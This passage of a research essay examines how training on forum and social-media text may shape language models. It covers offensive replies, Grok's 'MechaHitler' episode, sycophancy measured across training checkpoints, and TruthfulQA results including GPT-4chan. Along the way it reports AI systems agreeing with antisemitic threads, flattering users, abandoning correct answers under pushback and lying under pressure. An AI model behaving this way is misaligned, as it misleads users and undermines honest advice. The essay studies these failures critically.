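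The researchers had no data on silent readers, so they could not test this explanation. Perhaps most readers of an offensive comment in a sympathetic subreddit share its view. This is especially plausible for the half of the threads that came from subreddits with a lot of offensive content. Moderators may also have removed some of the angrier objections.

When the researchers searched the 5 million threads for training examples, their classifier confidently identified only about 10,000 disagreeing replies. The classifier was bad at detecting disagreement, so the true number was probably much higher. Still, a developer who wants a model to object to abuse may need to write examples of people doing so, because Reddit threads might not supply enough.

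### Polite models can still agree

Baheti and colleagues also tested BlenderBot, the Facebook chatbot pretrained on Reddit and then tuned on polite conversations between crowdworkers. They used 250 threads that ended with an offensive comment to compare it with DialoGPT and with a version of DialoGPT they had tuned on replies their classifiers rated as both inoffensive and neutral. Two people judged each reply, and a third settled disagreements.

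| Model | Offensive | Agreed with the comment | Disagreed | Made sense in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 26.0% | 21.2% | 7.2% | 65.2% |
| DialoGPT, further tuned | 18.4% | 17.2% | 8.4% | 77.2% |
| BlenderBot | 13.6% | 26.0% | 14.4% | 91.2% |

BlenderBot was the least offensive model but agreed with hostile comments the most, often with an opening such as "I know right?" The crowdworkers' conversations were partly meant to teach it empathy. Sympathising with the other person suits small talk but works badly when that person is insulting someone.

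However, BlenderBot also disagreed twice as often as DialoGPT. More of its replies made sense, so more of them either agreed or disagreed. Among those replies, 64% of BlenderBot's agreed with the offensive comment, compared with 75% of DialoGPT's. BlenderBot's higher rate of agreement across all replies may therefore partly reflect its greater coherence rather than a stronger tendency to agree with insults. The difference is only 12 replies out of 250, so chance could also explain it.

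Not all of this agreement was hostile. BlenderBot wrote 65 agreeing replies but only 34 offensive ones in total, so at least 31 of the agreeing replies were inoffensive. When a user ranted about the basketball player James Harden, for example, BlenderBot said it didn't like him either but that he was a great player.

The tuning experiments suggest that making a model less insulting does not by itself make it agree less with insults. When the researchers tuned DialoGPT only on inoffensive replies, their classifier found that the share of offensive replies on a set of 500 threads fell from 29.6% to 16.0%, while the share of replies that agreed rose from 13.8% to 18.4%. Agreement fell only when they also selected for neutral replies. The classifier then put it at 9.0%, but human judges found 17.2% in the smaller sample, so the classifier probably missed a lot of agreement. Because the researchers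 had left out disagreeing replies, this method taught the model to stay neutral rather than object.

### Recognising hostility and producing it

OPT, Meta's 2022 family of models, was better than GPT-3 at recognising hate speech but also more likely to write toxic text. Zhang and colleagues asked the largest version whether short statements were racist or sexist. Without examples in the prompt, its F1 score was 0.67, against 0.63 for GPT-3. With several examples and the option of answering "neither", it scored 0.81 and GPT-3 scored 0.67.

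To measure OPT's toxicity, the researchers gave it 10,000 short prompts and had it write 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each. A classifier then scored the continuations. OPT's were more toxic than those of GPT-3 or Google's PaLM. All three models wrote more toxic text when the prompt was more toxic.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the unmoderated social media text in OPT's training data made the model more likely to write toxic language, though it may also have helped the model detect such language. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a version of OPT without that text. They also note that OpenAI's service may have added safety controls to GPT-3, which could have affected the comparison with OPT.

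Social media conversations made up half of PaLM's training mixture, yet PaLM was less toxic than OPT, so a large share of such text is evidently not enough to make a model unusually toxic. Moderation may matter more than quantity, or the difference may come from another part of the training data.

Another of the tests used conversations and gave each model a score for unsafe replies, where lower is better. It included the Reddit-trained model from which Facebook made BlenderBot, so it also shows what tuning on polite conversation achieved:

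| Model | Harmless prompts | Unsafe prompts | Prompts meant to provoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit only | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| BlenderBot | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| OPT | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.28 |

Tuning on polite conversation made the Reddit model much safer, especially on harmless prompts. OPT had no such tuning, but it did as well as the tuned Reddit model on harmless prompts and worse than both the tuned and untuned versions on unsafe ones. This fits the idea that a model trained on a mixture of sources shows a forum's habits mainly when the prompt resembles a forum. But OPT was also about 65 times the size of the Reddit model, which may explain some of the difference.

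These models all date from 2022 or earlier, and none had the post-training that developers now use to discourage toxic replies. Their rates of hostility are therefore weak evidence of how hostile current assistants are. People often cite public failures of deployed chatbots instead, but the causes of those failures are harder to separate.

### Tay and Grok

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that was supposed to learn from its conversations, on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day it was posting racist and pro-Nazi messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Tay is weak evidence that training on Twitter makes a model hateful, though people often cite it as proof. Users deliberately provoked it, and they got some of the worst posts by telling it to repeat what they wrote. Microsoft did not publish enough to show how much of the rest Tay had learned from users. Tay also predates the kind of language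 model that runs today's chatbots.

Grok's failure in July 2025 involved a modern model, and its developer, xAI, explained it in detail. Grok can reply publicly on X when users tag it. On 8 July it began calling itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein*, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). TIME's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Apologizes Over Chatbot Grok’s ‘Horrific’ Antisemitic Posts* (2025) describes one of the worst exchanges. An account had called children killed in the Texas floods "future fascists", and a user asked which twentieth-century figure would best deal with such posts. Grok named Adolf Hitler, then suggested that the account holder's surname, which is often Jewish, was part of a pattern.

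The hostility could have come from Grok's training data, its system prompt or the posts it was answering. xAI blamed the combination of the prompt and the posts. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said that an update on 7 July had accidentally restored some outdated instructions, which were active for 16 hours. Through experiments, it identified three harmful ones. The first told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to reflect the tone and context of the post, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging.

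xAI said that these instructions led Grok to reinforce views already present in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused. In other words, the company described hostility by agreement. The posts supplied the hostile views, and the instructions told Grok to match them.

The instructions probably mattered. The worst posts appeared within a day of the update, and xAI said that the fault had not affected other services that used its models. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that system prompts can also change a model's answers quickly without any retraining. The New York Times tested this by asking Grok the same political questions under different versions of its prompt. The Decoder reports that by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to more than half the questions to the right. Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion, so the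 prompt did not control everything. These changes were in political opinion rather than hostility.

Outsiders could not fully check xAI's account because the company published no results from its experiments, and the line about offending people did not appear in the earlier prompts it had made public. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* adds that the revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims if empirical evidence supported them, so xAI evidently did not consider this encouragement harmful by itself.

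xAI also said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". This goes further than its evidence. None of the three instructions mentions Jews or Hitler, and a different model might have refused to match the tone of an antisemitic thread. When a user asked about the surname remark, Grok explained that it was referring to a meme. It could have learned the meme in training or encountered it in posts while answering. Even if it came from training, it need not have come from X, because news articles about antisemitism also describe such memes.

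Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said at the time that Grok had been "too eager to please", which could describe the model as well as its prompt. According to Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025), Musk later complained that attempts to make Grok less "woke" turned it into MechaHitler too easily. PolitiFact concluded that Grok's training and the material it gathers probably both played a role. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much X posts in the training data contributed.

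Musk's complaint about "garbage" in training data doesn't settle the question. Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) reported it two weeks before the incident, when Musk was unhappy with other answers from Grok. SpacexAI's 2026 disclosure that it pretrained on X posts doesn't settle it either, because it covers a later model.

People can easily mistake something a model has just found for part of its character. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes xAI's explanation of a related fault in the newer Grok 4, which gave bad answers when asked for its surname. It had no surname, so it searched the internet and found the viral meme about MechaHitler. Anyone who saw only the answer could have concluded that Grok still identified with Hitler. xAI changed the prompt to tell Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

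In another case, users directly asked Grok for offensive material. TechRadar's *Elon Musk’s Grok sparks outrage with vulgar posts about religion* reports that Grok wrote vulgar posts about religious groups and football disasters, which led to complaints from clubs and British officials. The posts show that Grok's safeguards were weak, but not that it would insult people who had asked for something else.

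Public incidents are a poor way to estimate how often language models are hostile or agree with hostile comments, because people share the most shocking replies and ignore the ordinary ones. Many more users also try to provoke a chatbot once they learn that it will say outrageous things. Many of the Grok posts were later deleted, so researchers can't easily reconstruct what happened.

A controlled test would give several models the same instructions and hostile threads. If only Grok joined in the hostility, the model would have to be part of the explanation. To find out whether training on X posts was responsible, xAI would also need to train two otherwise identical models, one with the posts and one without, and compare their replies to hostile threads and ordinary requests.

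## Sycophancy and where in training it appears

According to xAI, Grok went wrong by adopting whatever views were already expressed in a thread. A sycophantic model does much the same with its user's views. Researchers have measured sycophancy at hundreds of points in training, but none of the studies below compares otherwise identical models trained with and without forum text, so the evidence about platforms is indirect. It comes from comparing chatbots with forum users and from finding when in training sycophancy appears.

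### Four behaviours with one name

A model defers to a stated opinion when it shifts its answer towards a view the user included with the question, such as "I think the answer is B". It gives way under pushback when it drops an answer because the user objects. It validates excessively when it reassures people or takes their side even though they have described behaving badly. It panders to an audience when it writes what onlookers will reward, as the models in El and Zou's competitions learned to do.

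A model can be prone to one kind of sycophancy and resist another. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured excessive validation and found high rates in GPT-4o and the lowest in Gemini 1.5 Flash. In an earlier test of how models respond to pushback on factual questions, Gemini was the more sycophantic of the two.

Platforms probably contain these behaviours in very different amounts. Pandering to an audience is common, because likes and votes come mostly from onlookers. Validation varies by forum, and a support group will have far more of it than r/AmITheAsshole. Giving way without a reason is probably rare. Strangers often reply to contradict each other, although offensive comments attract more agreement, and people who are losing an argument can stop replying, which leaves no text to train on. Even on r/ChangeMyView, where users announce that they have changed their minds, they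 are expected to explain why. These are inferences from how the sites work, and a count of each behaviour in a forum archive would be better evidence.

### Chatbots and forum users on the same posts

ELEPHANT tests models for what Cheng and colleagues call social sycophancy, or protecting a user's self-image too much. They gave 11 models 3,027 requests for advice that people had also answered. They also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole in which the consensus was that the poster was at fault, and compared the models' replies with the top-voted comments. GPT-4o labelled all the replies, and its labels matched the majority view of three human annotators at least 83% of the time.

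| Behaviour | People, advice requests | Models, advice requests | Models' lead over top comments, at-fault posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or views | 22% | 72% | 50 points |
| Avoids giving direct guidance | 21% | 84% | 57 points |
| Accepts the user's framing | 60% | 88% | 34 points |

Gemini 1.5 Flash was the exception on posts where the poster was at fault. It validated posters about as often as the top comments did and accepted the posters' framing less often. GPT-5, which OpenAI had presented as less sycophantic, still validated posters 45 percentage points more often than the comments did.

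The choice of posts exaggerates this gap. Cheng and colleagues selected posts where Reddit had blamed the poster, so the top comment nearly always finds fault, and any model that disagrees with the crowd will look lenient. The same problem affects a widely quoted result in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), by many of the same researchers. Models took the poster's side in 51% of cases where the Reddit consensus did not, and the human figure is 0% only because of how the cases were chosen. But selection can't explain the equally wide gap in validation on ordinary advice requests. For the 2026 study's broader comparison, The Decoder reports a human rate of 39% and rates 38 to 55 percentage points higher for the 11 models.

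To test whether the models were simply more lenient than Redditors, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 conflicts in which Reddit users had cleared the poster and used GPT-4o to retell each one from the other party's side. A model that judged the conduct consistently would clear only one of the two narrators. On average, the models cleared both in 48% of conflicts, with a range from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama 3 8B.

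BlueDot's *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* reports that 52% of the retellings had lost important details, and that using only the faithful ones lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points. A model that hardly ever blames anyone, whoever is telling the story, would also score badly on this test.

Such leniency could come from Reddit. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the ELEPHANT paper, points out that r/AmITheAsshole itself clears a disproportionate share of posters. A model that had learned the usual verdict would give it too often. When asked only for a verdict, GPT-4o cleared 52% of the posters whom Redditors had blamed but blamed only 5% of those Redditors had cleared, which fits this explanation. However, a lean towards one verdict doesn't explain the extra reassurance and vagueness.

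Some of the sycophancy users see may not come from training. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the Reddit tests on newer models, including ChatGPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They sent the same posts through the public chat apps and through the interfaces that developers use. The apps were generally more sycophantic, and in the most extreme case the odds of a sycophantic reply were 7.6 times as high. But on the two-sided conflicts, DeepSeek's model was much more sycophantic through the developer interface, where it cleared both narrators in 82% of conflicts, compared with 43% in the app. Apps can add their own instructions and settings, so a model's score through one route doesn't reliably predict its score through the other.

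Warmth can also be part of good advice. In *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026), teachers, counsellors and others experienced in advising people ranked replies to posts on r/getdisciplined, a self-discipline forum, without being told who had written them. They ranked replies by GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the top-voted comments for effectiveness, and by a wider margin for likely long-term benefit.

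### Why the gap counts against simple inheritance

Chatbots validate people far more often than Redditors do, so something other than copying Reddit must have raised the rate. Forum text may even lower it, in which case removing that text from the training data would make a model more flattering.

One reply is that models could learn deference from other parts of the pretraining data, such as customer service exchanges, letters to clients and advice columns, in which one person is trying to keep another happy. If a model's output depends on what kind of speaker is likely to come next, a request addressed to a helpful assistant will produce similar writing, and hostile Reddit comments will have little influence on the answer. This is plausible, but it attributes sycophancy to pretraining on those texts rather than on social platform conversation.

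In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 13 small models play 275 invented characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and respond to users who stated an opinion and asked for agreement. In nine of the models, the more agreeable characters agreed more often. But in most models the characters agreed less, on average, than the model did as a generic assistant. Llama 3.1 8B agreed 36% of the time as an assistant and 5% in character. The figures are rough because they come from a keyword search of the answers, but they suggest that much of the sycophancy belongs to the assistant role.

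### Yielding at 741 checkpoints

Huang and Cai provide the most detailed record of when models start to yield. They tested 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining, across 30 open model lineages. A lineage is one model's path from early pretraining to release.

Each test started with a short moral account, such as one by a person who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, "wrong" in one version and "acceptable" in another, so that every checkpoint started from the same answers. The user then stated an opinion, objected without naming an alternative, or made a neutral remark about having looked at the question again, and the model gave a second verdict.

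A model's tendency to give way to an opposing opinion was

S = ½ Σ [flip(v, opposing opinion) − flip(v, neutral remark)], summed over the two planted verdicts v,

where flip is the probability that the second verdict differs from the planted one. A score of 0.5 means that the opinion made a change of verdict 50 percentage points more likely than the neutral remark did. The subtraction is essential because weak models also change their answers for no reason. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo-3 7B abandoned the planted verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark.

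Most lineages yielded before post-training began, but the behaviour appeared at different points. In OLMo-3 7B, the score rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of the start of mid-training, when data containing instructions and answers entered the mixture. In Apertus 8B, it stayed low throughout pretraining and then rose from 0.10 to 0.27 at instruction tuning. K2-Horizon 3.7B was already yielding at its earliest available checkpoint and showed no clear trend over the next 52. Post-training raised the score in some lineages and lowered it in others, typically by about 0.11.

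Instruction data is an obvious possible cause of the OLMo-3 result, since it consists largely of an assistant doing what a user asks. But Apertus also had instruction-style text in its pretraining data and did not show the same rise. The test format may also matter. Huang and Cai saw the OLMo-3 rise when they marked the speakers with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, and the early checkpoints failed a comprehension check in the usual chat format. The model might have yielded more partly because it had just learned how conversations with those labels go. Several parts of training changed at once in these lineages, and no comparison isolates forum text, so the study can't show what forums contributed.

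Huang and Cai also tested whether a released model yields on the same accounts as its earlier checkpoints. They recorded how much each checkpoint yielded on each of the 240 accounts, then used that pattern to predict the released model's pattern. Their score allows for answers that a checkpoint would have changed anyway. It is 0 if the checkpoint's pattern adds nothing to the prediction and 1 if it predicts the released model's pattern perfectly. The base models had a median score of 0.03. Checkpoints taken after instruction tuning scored between 0.39 and 0.89 in the OLMo-3 and Tülu-3 lineages, and most checkpoints taken after preference tuning scored above 0.78.

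Two assistants built on the same base model can therefore have different weaknesses. Hermes 3 and Meta's assistant both come from Llama 3.1 8B. When an opposing opinion was added to the peanut account, the chance that Hermes 3 would change its verdict rose from 12% to 94%, while the chance for Meta's assistant rose from 49% to 60%. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no instruction tuning, were exceptions and kept much more of the base model's pattern.

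Forum text might affect how readily a base model gives in to users, but post-training mostly determines which questions a finished assistant gives in on.

### The dispute over base models

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) recounts a years-long disagreement about whether base models are sycophantic at all. In 2022, Perez and colleagues reported that large pretrained models already agreed with a user's stated opinion, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, the blogger nostalgebraist reran one of their tests, on opinions about language research, with OpenAI's models. The base models showed little or no sycophancy, and only the later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user. The same year, Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in the larger base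 versions of PaLM. Social media conversations made up half of PaLM's training mixture, but there was no version trained without them for comparison.

Yao and colleagues argue that the two sides were partly measuring different things. They tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages on multiple-choice questions and separated how strongly a suggestion moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. The model's lead is

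lead = log p(its own answer) − log p(the suggested answer),

and the push is the amount by which a suggestion reduces that lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose one model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested one 20%, a lead of about 1.1. Another gives them 90% and 2%, a lead of about 3.8. A push of 2 changes the first model's answer and leaves the second's alone, although both were influenced equally.

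Post-training made the lead of the models' preferred answers two to twenty times as large, so the models could switch answers less often without giving the user's opinion any less weight. Every base model already gave some sources more weight than others, moving further for a professor's claim than for one from a stranger who was usually wrong. Yao and colleagues compared ten pairs of suggestions in each lineage and dataset, and in 196 of 200 cases the same suggestion had the larger effect before and after post-training. Deference to a claim in the prompt therefore seems to come from pretraining. But much of it may be simple repetition of an answer named in the prompt, because mentioning B as one of the options had at least half the effect of a professor saying that the answer was B.

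When the user pushed back with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the three base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers, while released assistants typically dropped more than half of their low-confidence answers. When the user named another answer after the model had responded, post-trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of questions. The same suggestion changed only 12% to 52% of their answers when it came with the original question.

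That conflicts with Huang and Cai's finding that most lineages gave way under pressure before post-training. Planting the verdicts may explain some of the difference, since a model may readily drop an answer it would never have chosen. Neither method is obviously better, because planting gives every checkpoint the same starting point, while using a model's own answers is closer to a real conversation.

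In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three kinds of test on each training stage of three open models. Each cell below gives the sycophancy rates for the base model, the instruction-tuned model and the released model, in that order.

| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer after a rebuttal | 65.9% → 53.4% → 42.6% | 78.4% → 60.5% → 67.9% | 59.0% → 50.9% → 45.7% |
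| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 71.4% → 91.8% → 91.7% | 71.6% → 79.6% → 93.5% | 72.1% → 84.8% → 93.5% |
| Social sycophancy (ELEPHANT) | 41.2% → 76.6% → 74.5% | 52.9% → 83.9% → 86.8% | 47.5% → 74.5% → 74.0% |

The high rates for base models in the first row should be read with caution. The rebuttals often supported a wrong answer with invented arguments and citations, which made them much stronger than a bare objection. For base models, the prompt also ended with the words "Revised Answer:", which strongly implies that the answer should change.

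The second row uses the same kind of test as the original dispute, and a neutral model would score 50%. All three base models sided with the user more than 70% of the time, which supports Perez and colleagues. However, "base model" now covers more than it did in 2022. OLMo 3's base model, for example, has been through mid-training with instruction data. Nostalgebraist could have been right about OpenAI's older models even though recent base models behave differently.

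Social sycophancy, on which chatbots differ so much from Redditors, rose most during instruction tuning. Reassurance and vagueness jumped at that stage in all three models, while the tendency to accept the user's framing was already present in the base models. Preference tuning, which is usually blamed for sycophancy, added little. But it may have had an indirect effect, because much of the instruction data was written by other chatbots that had been through preference tuning and could have passed on a flattering manner in their example answers.

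Yang and colleagues also tried to trace sycophancy to particular training data. In each model, they found a direction linked to agreeing with users, similar to a persona vector, and measured how strongly different texts activated it. Pretraining text scored lowest in all three models. This is weak evidence about forums, because none of the pretraining samples came from a dedicated forum archive. The measure seems to respond to a pleasant tone as well as to sycophancy. In two of the models, the highest-scoring datasets consisted of maths problems about invented people, such as a Mr. Johnson who takes his children to the pool.

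### What votes reward

Forum text can also influence the reward in training, through votes. Votes can help train a preference model, which scores answers so that another model can learn to produce better ones. In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic first trained a preference model on millions of ranked pairs from Reddit, the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange and Wikipedia's edit history. The model then needed fewer comparisons from paid workers. Stanford Human Preferences, the collection of paired Reddit comments, can serve the same purpose.

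Training on such pairs usually reduces

L = − log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer)),

where r is the score that the preference model gives an answer and σ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The calculation uses only which answer won. A comment may have more votes because it is correct, funny or kind, or because it insults someone the forum dislikes, and the preference model has to work out from many examples which of these qualities matter.

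Whether votes encourage sycophancy depends partly on who casts them. When a chatbot's users choose between two answers, they are often judging replies to themselves. Most Reddit voters are reading replies to somebody else, and may enjoy seeing that person corrected. On r/AmITheAsshole posts where the poster is judged to be at fault, the top-voted comment usually blames the poster. Training on votes could therefore discourage a model from flattering the user but still teach it to please a crowd. If the user belongs to that crowd, the result would be hard to tell from ordinary sycophancy. This is a real possibility in political forums, given how closely karma in r/politics followed the local style.

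The limited evidence fits this distinction. In what they describe as a preliminary check, Yang and colleagues found that Stanford Human Preferences activated their sycophancy direction less than either the instruction data or the usual preference data did in all three models. Cheng and colleagues found a small lean towards validation in chatbot preference data. In 1,445 pairs of answers to requests for advice, 38% of the preferred answers validated the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. Neither group trained a model on forum votes and then measured its sycophancy, which would be a much better test.

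### Training for warmth

A friendly manner can make a model more sycophantic without any platform text. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots and had the chatbots' replies rewritten to sound warmer without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

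The warm models made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Error rates were between 4% and 35% before the training and rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. (The paper's summary gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points.) When the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models made 11 points more errors than the originals. Only about 4 of those points can be attributed to sycophancy in the strict sense, because the warm models also did worse when users expressed no belief. The gap reached almost 12 points when users said that they were sad.

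Fine-tuning alone probably did not cause the extra errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. Most of the warm models also did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had not simply become less capable. Telling a model to be warm in its system prompt had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

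These results offer a simpler explanation for the gap between chatbots and Redditors. Developers want assistants to sound kind, and a few thousand kind replies were enough to make a model more willing to accept a user's mistakes. The experiment doesn't show how much of the sycophancy in commercial models arises this way, because their developers use far more, and more varied, examples. Some of those examples may teach a model to disagree politely.

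## Honesty about the world and about the model itself

If a warm model agrees that London is the capital of France, it has said something false but isn't necessarily dishonest. It may have lost the right answer, copied a common mistake, or asserted something it represents as false. A model can also make false claims about itself. Training on conversation could contribute to each of these four problems in a different way.

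### Four kinds of false statement

Some of a model's errors occur because it hasn't learned the answer. In 2021, GPT-3 multiplied 1,241 by 123 and got 14,812, when the answer is 152,643. It probably wasn't copying anyone, because few people would ever have written that particular mistake. Training on social platform conversation could cause such errors only indirectly, by replacing more informative text or by disturbing what an already trained model knew.

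Next-token training on conversation can directly teach a model to repeat common falsehoods, because the model learns to reproduce people's mistakes accurately. Suppose 70% of the posts about medieval beer make the false claim that people drank it because the water was unsafe. A model that predicts these posts well gives that claim a probability of about 70% in a similar discussion. If the developer has the model always choose the most likely answer, it will repeat the claim every time.

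Here, lying means asserting something that the model represents as false. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates lies from mistakes by putting a model under pressure to make a false statement, then asking it about the same point three times without pressure. The answer given under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the others, whether or not it is true. Training on conversation could teach a model to do this by showing it which speakers make claims that other text contradicts. This behavior is more worrying in an assistant answering an ordinary question than in a model continuing a conspiracy forum's thread, where the model is only imitating a speaker.

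Post-training may be a more important cause of such behaviour. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports how closely a model's claims followed the information available to it, from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The score fell from 0.575 to 0.269 after reinforcement learning from human feedback. A separate multiple-choice test suggested that the model could still largely identify the truth but reported it less reliably. Rewards for pleasing an audience could have a similar effect even without training on forum text.

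A language model can learn to make false claims about itself from true statements by people. For example, a parent may truthfully post "I have two children", but the claim is false when a model writes it. A developer could therefore remove every inaccurate comment from a forum archive and still train a model to make this claim.

### TruthfulQA and the larger models that did worse

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely given the model's training text. It contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. One is about what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. The best model, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, avoided false statements on 58% of the questions. A person with internet access did so on 94%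 of a sample of the questions.

Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered, "You smash a mirror," while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. A larger model predicts its training text more accurately, which should reduce arithmetic mistakes but also makes it better at reproducing superstitions.

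Large models could also have answered the questions wrongly for some other reason, especially since the researchers had discarded many that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right. But when the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. Rewording the original questions made little difference, and GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend as GPT-3 even though the researchers had not used it to select questions. These results are good evidence that the models were imitating human mistakes.

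These results are not evidence that the mistakes came from social platforms. GPT-2, one of the models tested, was trained on a corpus that contained no Reddit comments. People also repeat superstitions in novels, newspapers and advice books.

Lin and colleagues counted any answer that avoided a false statement as truthful, including "no comment" and true but irrelevant remarks. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. Different prompts changed how often GPT-3's answers were true but not how often they were both true and informative, so more cautious prompts mainly replaced false answers with uninformative ones.

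TruthfulQA's finding that larger models were less truthful applies to models trained mostly to predict text. Lin and colleagues expected fine-tuning to help, and it did. By the end of 2021, OpenAI had trained WebGPT to search the web before answering, and its larger versions were more truthful than its smaller ones. TruthfulQA is therefore not good evidence now that larger assistants are generally less truthful.

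The original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA has also turned out to be a poor test. TurnTrout (2025) reported in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that simple rules could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the questions, because the wording of the options gave so much away. Lin and colleagues responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer, matched more closely in length and form. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, was probably close to human performance on it.

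### The 4chan model that scored higher

In June 2022, the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher released GPT-4chan, a version of the open 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J that he had fine-tuned on three and a half years of posts from /pol/, 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. Bots running the model wrote more than 30,000 posts on the board in a few days, many of them offensive. Yet Kilcher reported in the model's documentation that it significantly outperformed both GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA.

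In a video, Kilcher said that training on 4chan "measurably leads to a more truthful model". Fortune (2022) reported that he also acknowledged that the benchmark's shortcomings might explain the result.

GPT-4chan scored 22.5% on the multiple-choice questions, while random guessing would score 22.6%. GPT-J and GPT-3 had scored below chance because the wrong options included popular myths they had learned. A model that forgot those myths, along with much else, would move up towards chance without learning any true answers. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, pointed out that fine-tuning GPT-J on random strings of characters would probably have raised its score even more.

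GPT-4chan also did better when it wrote its own answers. But a reply that ignored the question could count as truthful, and the model that graded the answers had probably not been trained on anything like a 4chan post. Lin and colleagues' trivia questions would have helped show whether GPT-4chan had become more truthful or had only forgotten things, since forgetting should lower its score on them.

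### Reddit posts and truthfulness in 2026

The closest recent experiment compares training on posts by people with training on posts by AI systems. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) collected 232,000 posts from Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where AI agents write almost everything. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant, on these posts and separately on the same number of Reddit samples. Heavier training meant more passes through the data and changes to more parameters. They then tested each model on the original multiple-choice TruthfulQA. The "best answer" column below shows how often the model chose the one correct option, and the other column shows how much probability it gave to true answers when several were available.

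| Fine-tuning | Best answer | Probability on true answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 56.4% |
| Reddit, light | 20.9% | 39.4% |
| Reddit, medium | 21.3% | 39.3% |
| Reddit, heavy | 21.4% | 40.1% |
| Moltbook, light | 23.1% | 41.2% |
| Moltbook, medium | 21.2% | 41.0% |
| Moltbook, heavy | 18.7% | 37.1% |

The drop is large, but it doesn't show that Qwen had adopted false beliefs from Reddit. The Reddit models ended up slightly below chance, close to GPT-4chan's score. Forgetting could explain why both GPT-J's score, which rose after training on 4chan, and Qwen's, which fell after training on Reddit, moved towards chance. The whole drop also came from the first pass through the Reddit posts, whereas we might expect false beliefs learned from the posts to accumulate with further passes.

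The wording of the options could also affect the results, because this kind of test measures the probability a model assigns to each answer. A model that has just trained on informal posts may assign a lower probability to a careful, qualified answer simply because few posts are worded that way.

A hostile tone probably didn't cause the loss. A classifier labeled anger as the dominant emotion in only 0.03% of the Moltbook posts, yet training on them lowered the scores about as much as training on Reddit did. Brach and colleagues suggest that the loss is a general effect of fine-tuning on social media content. But they didn't test books or ordinary web pages, so it could equally be an effect of fine-tuning an assistant on any raw text. In Xing and colleagues' experiment, web pages lowered Llama's reasoning score as much as random tweets did.

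No experiment from 2025 or 2026 isolates the effect of platform conversation on truthfulness or lying. Brach and colleagues' study comes closest because it varies the source of the text, but it used one outdated test and one model, which was already an assistant before the study's training began.

### Jokes that a model reads literally

In May 2024, one of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, included advice to add glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese from sliding off. The advice closely matched a joke posted on Reddit about 11 years earlier. Another summary included advice to eat a small rock every day, which came from a satirical article in *The Onion*.

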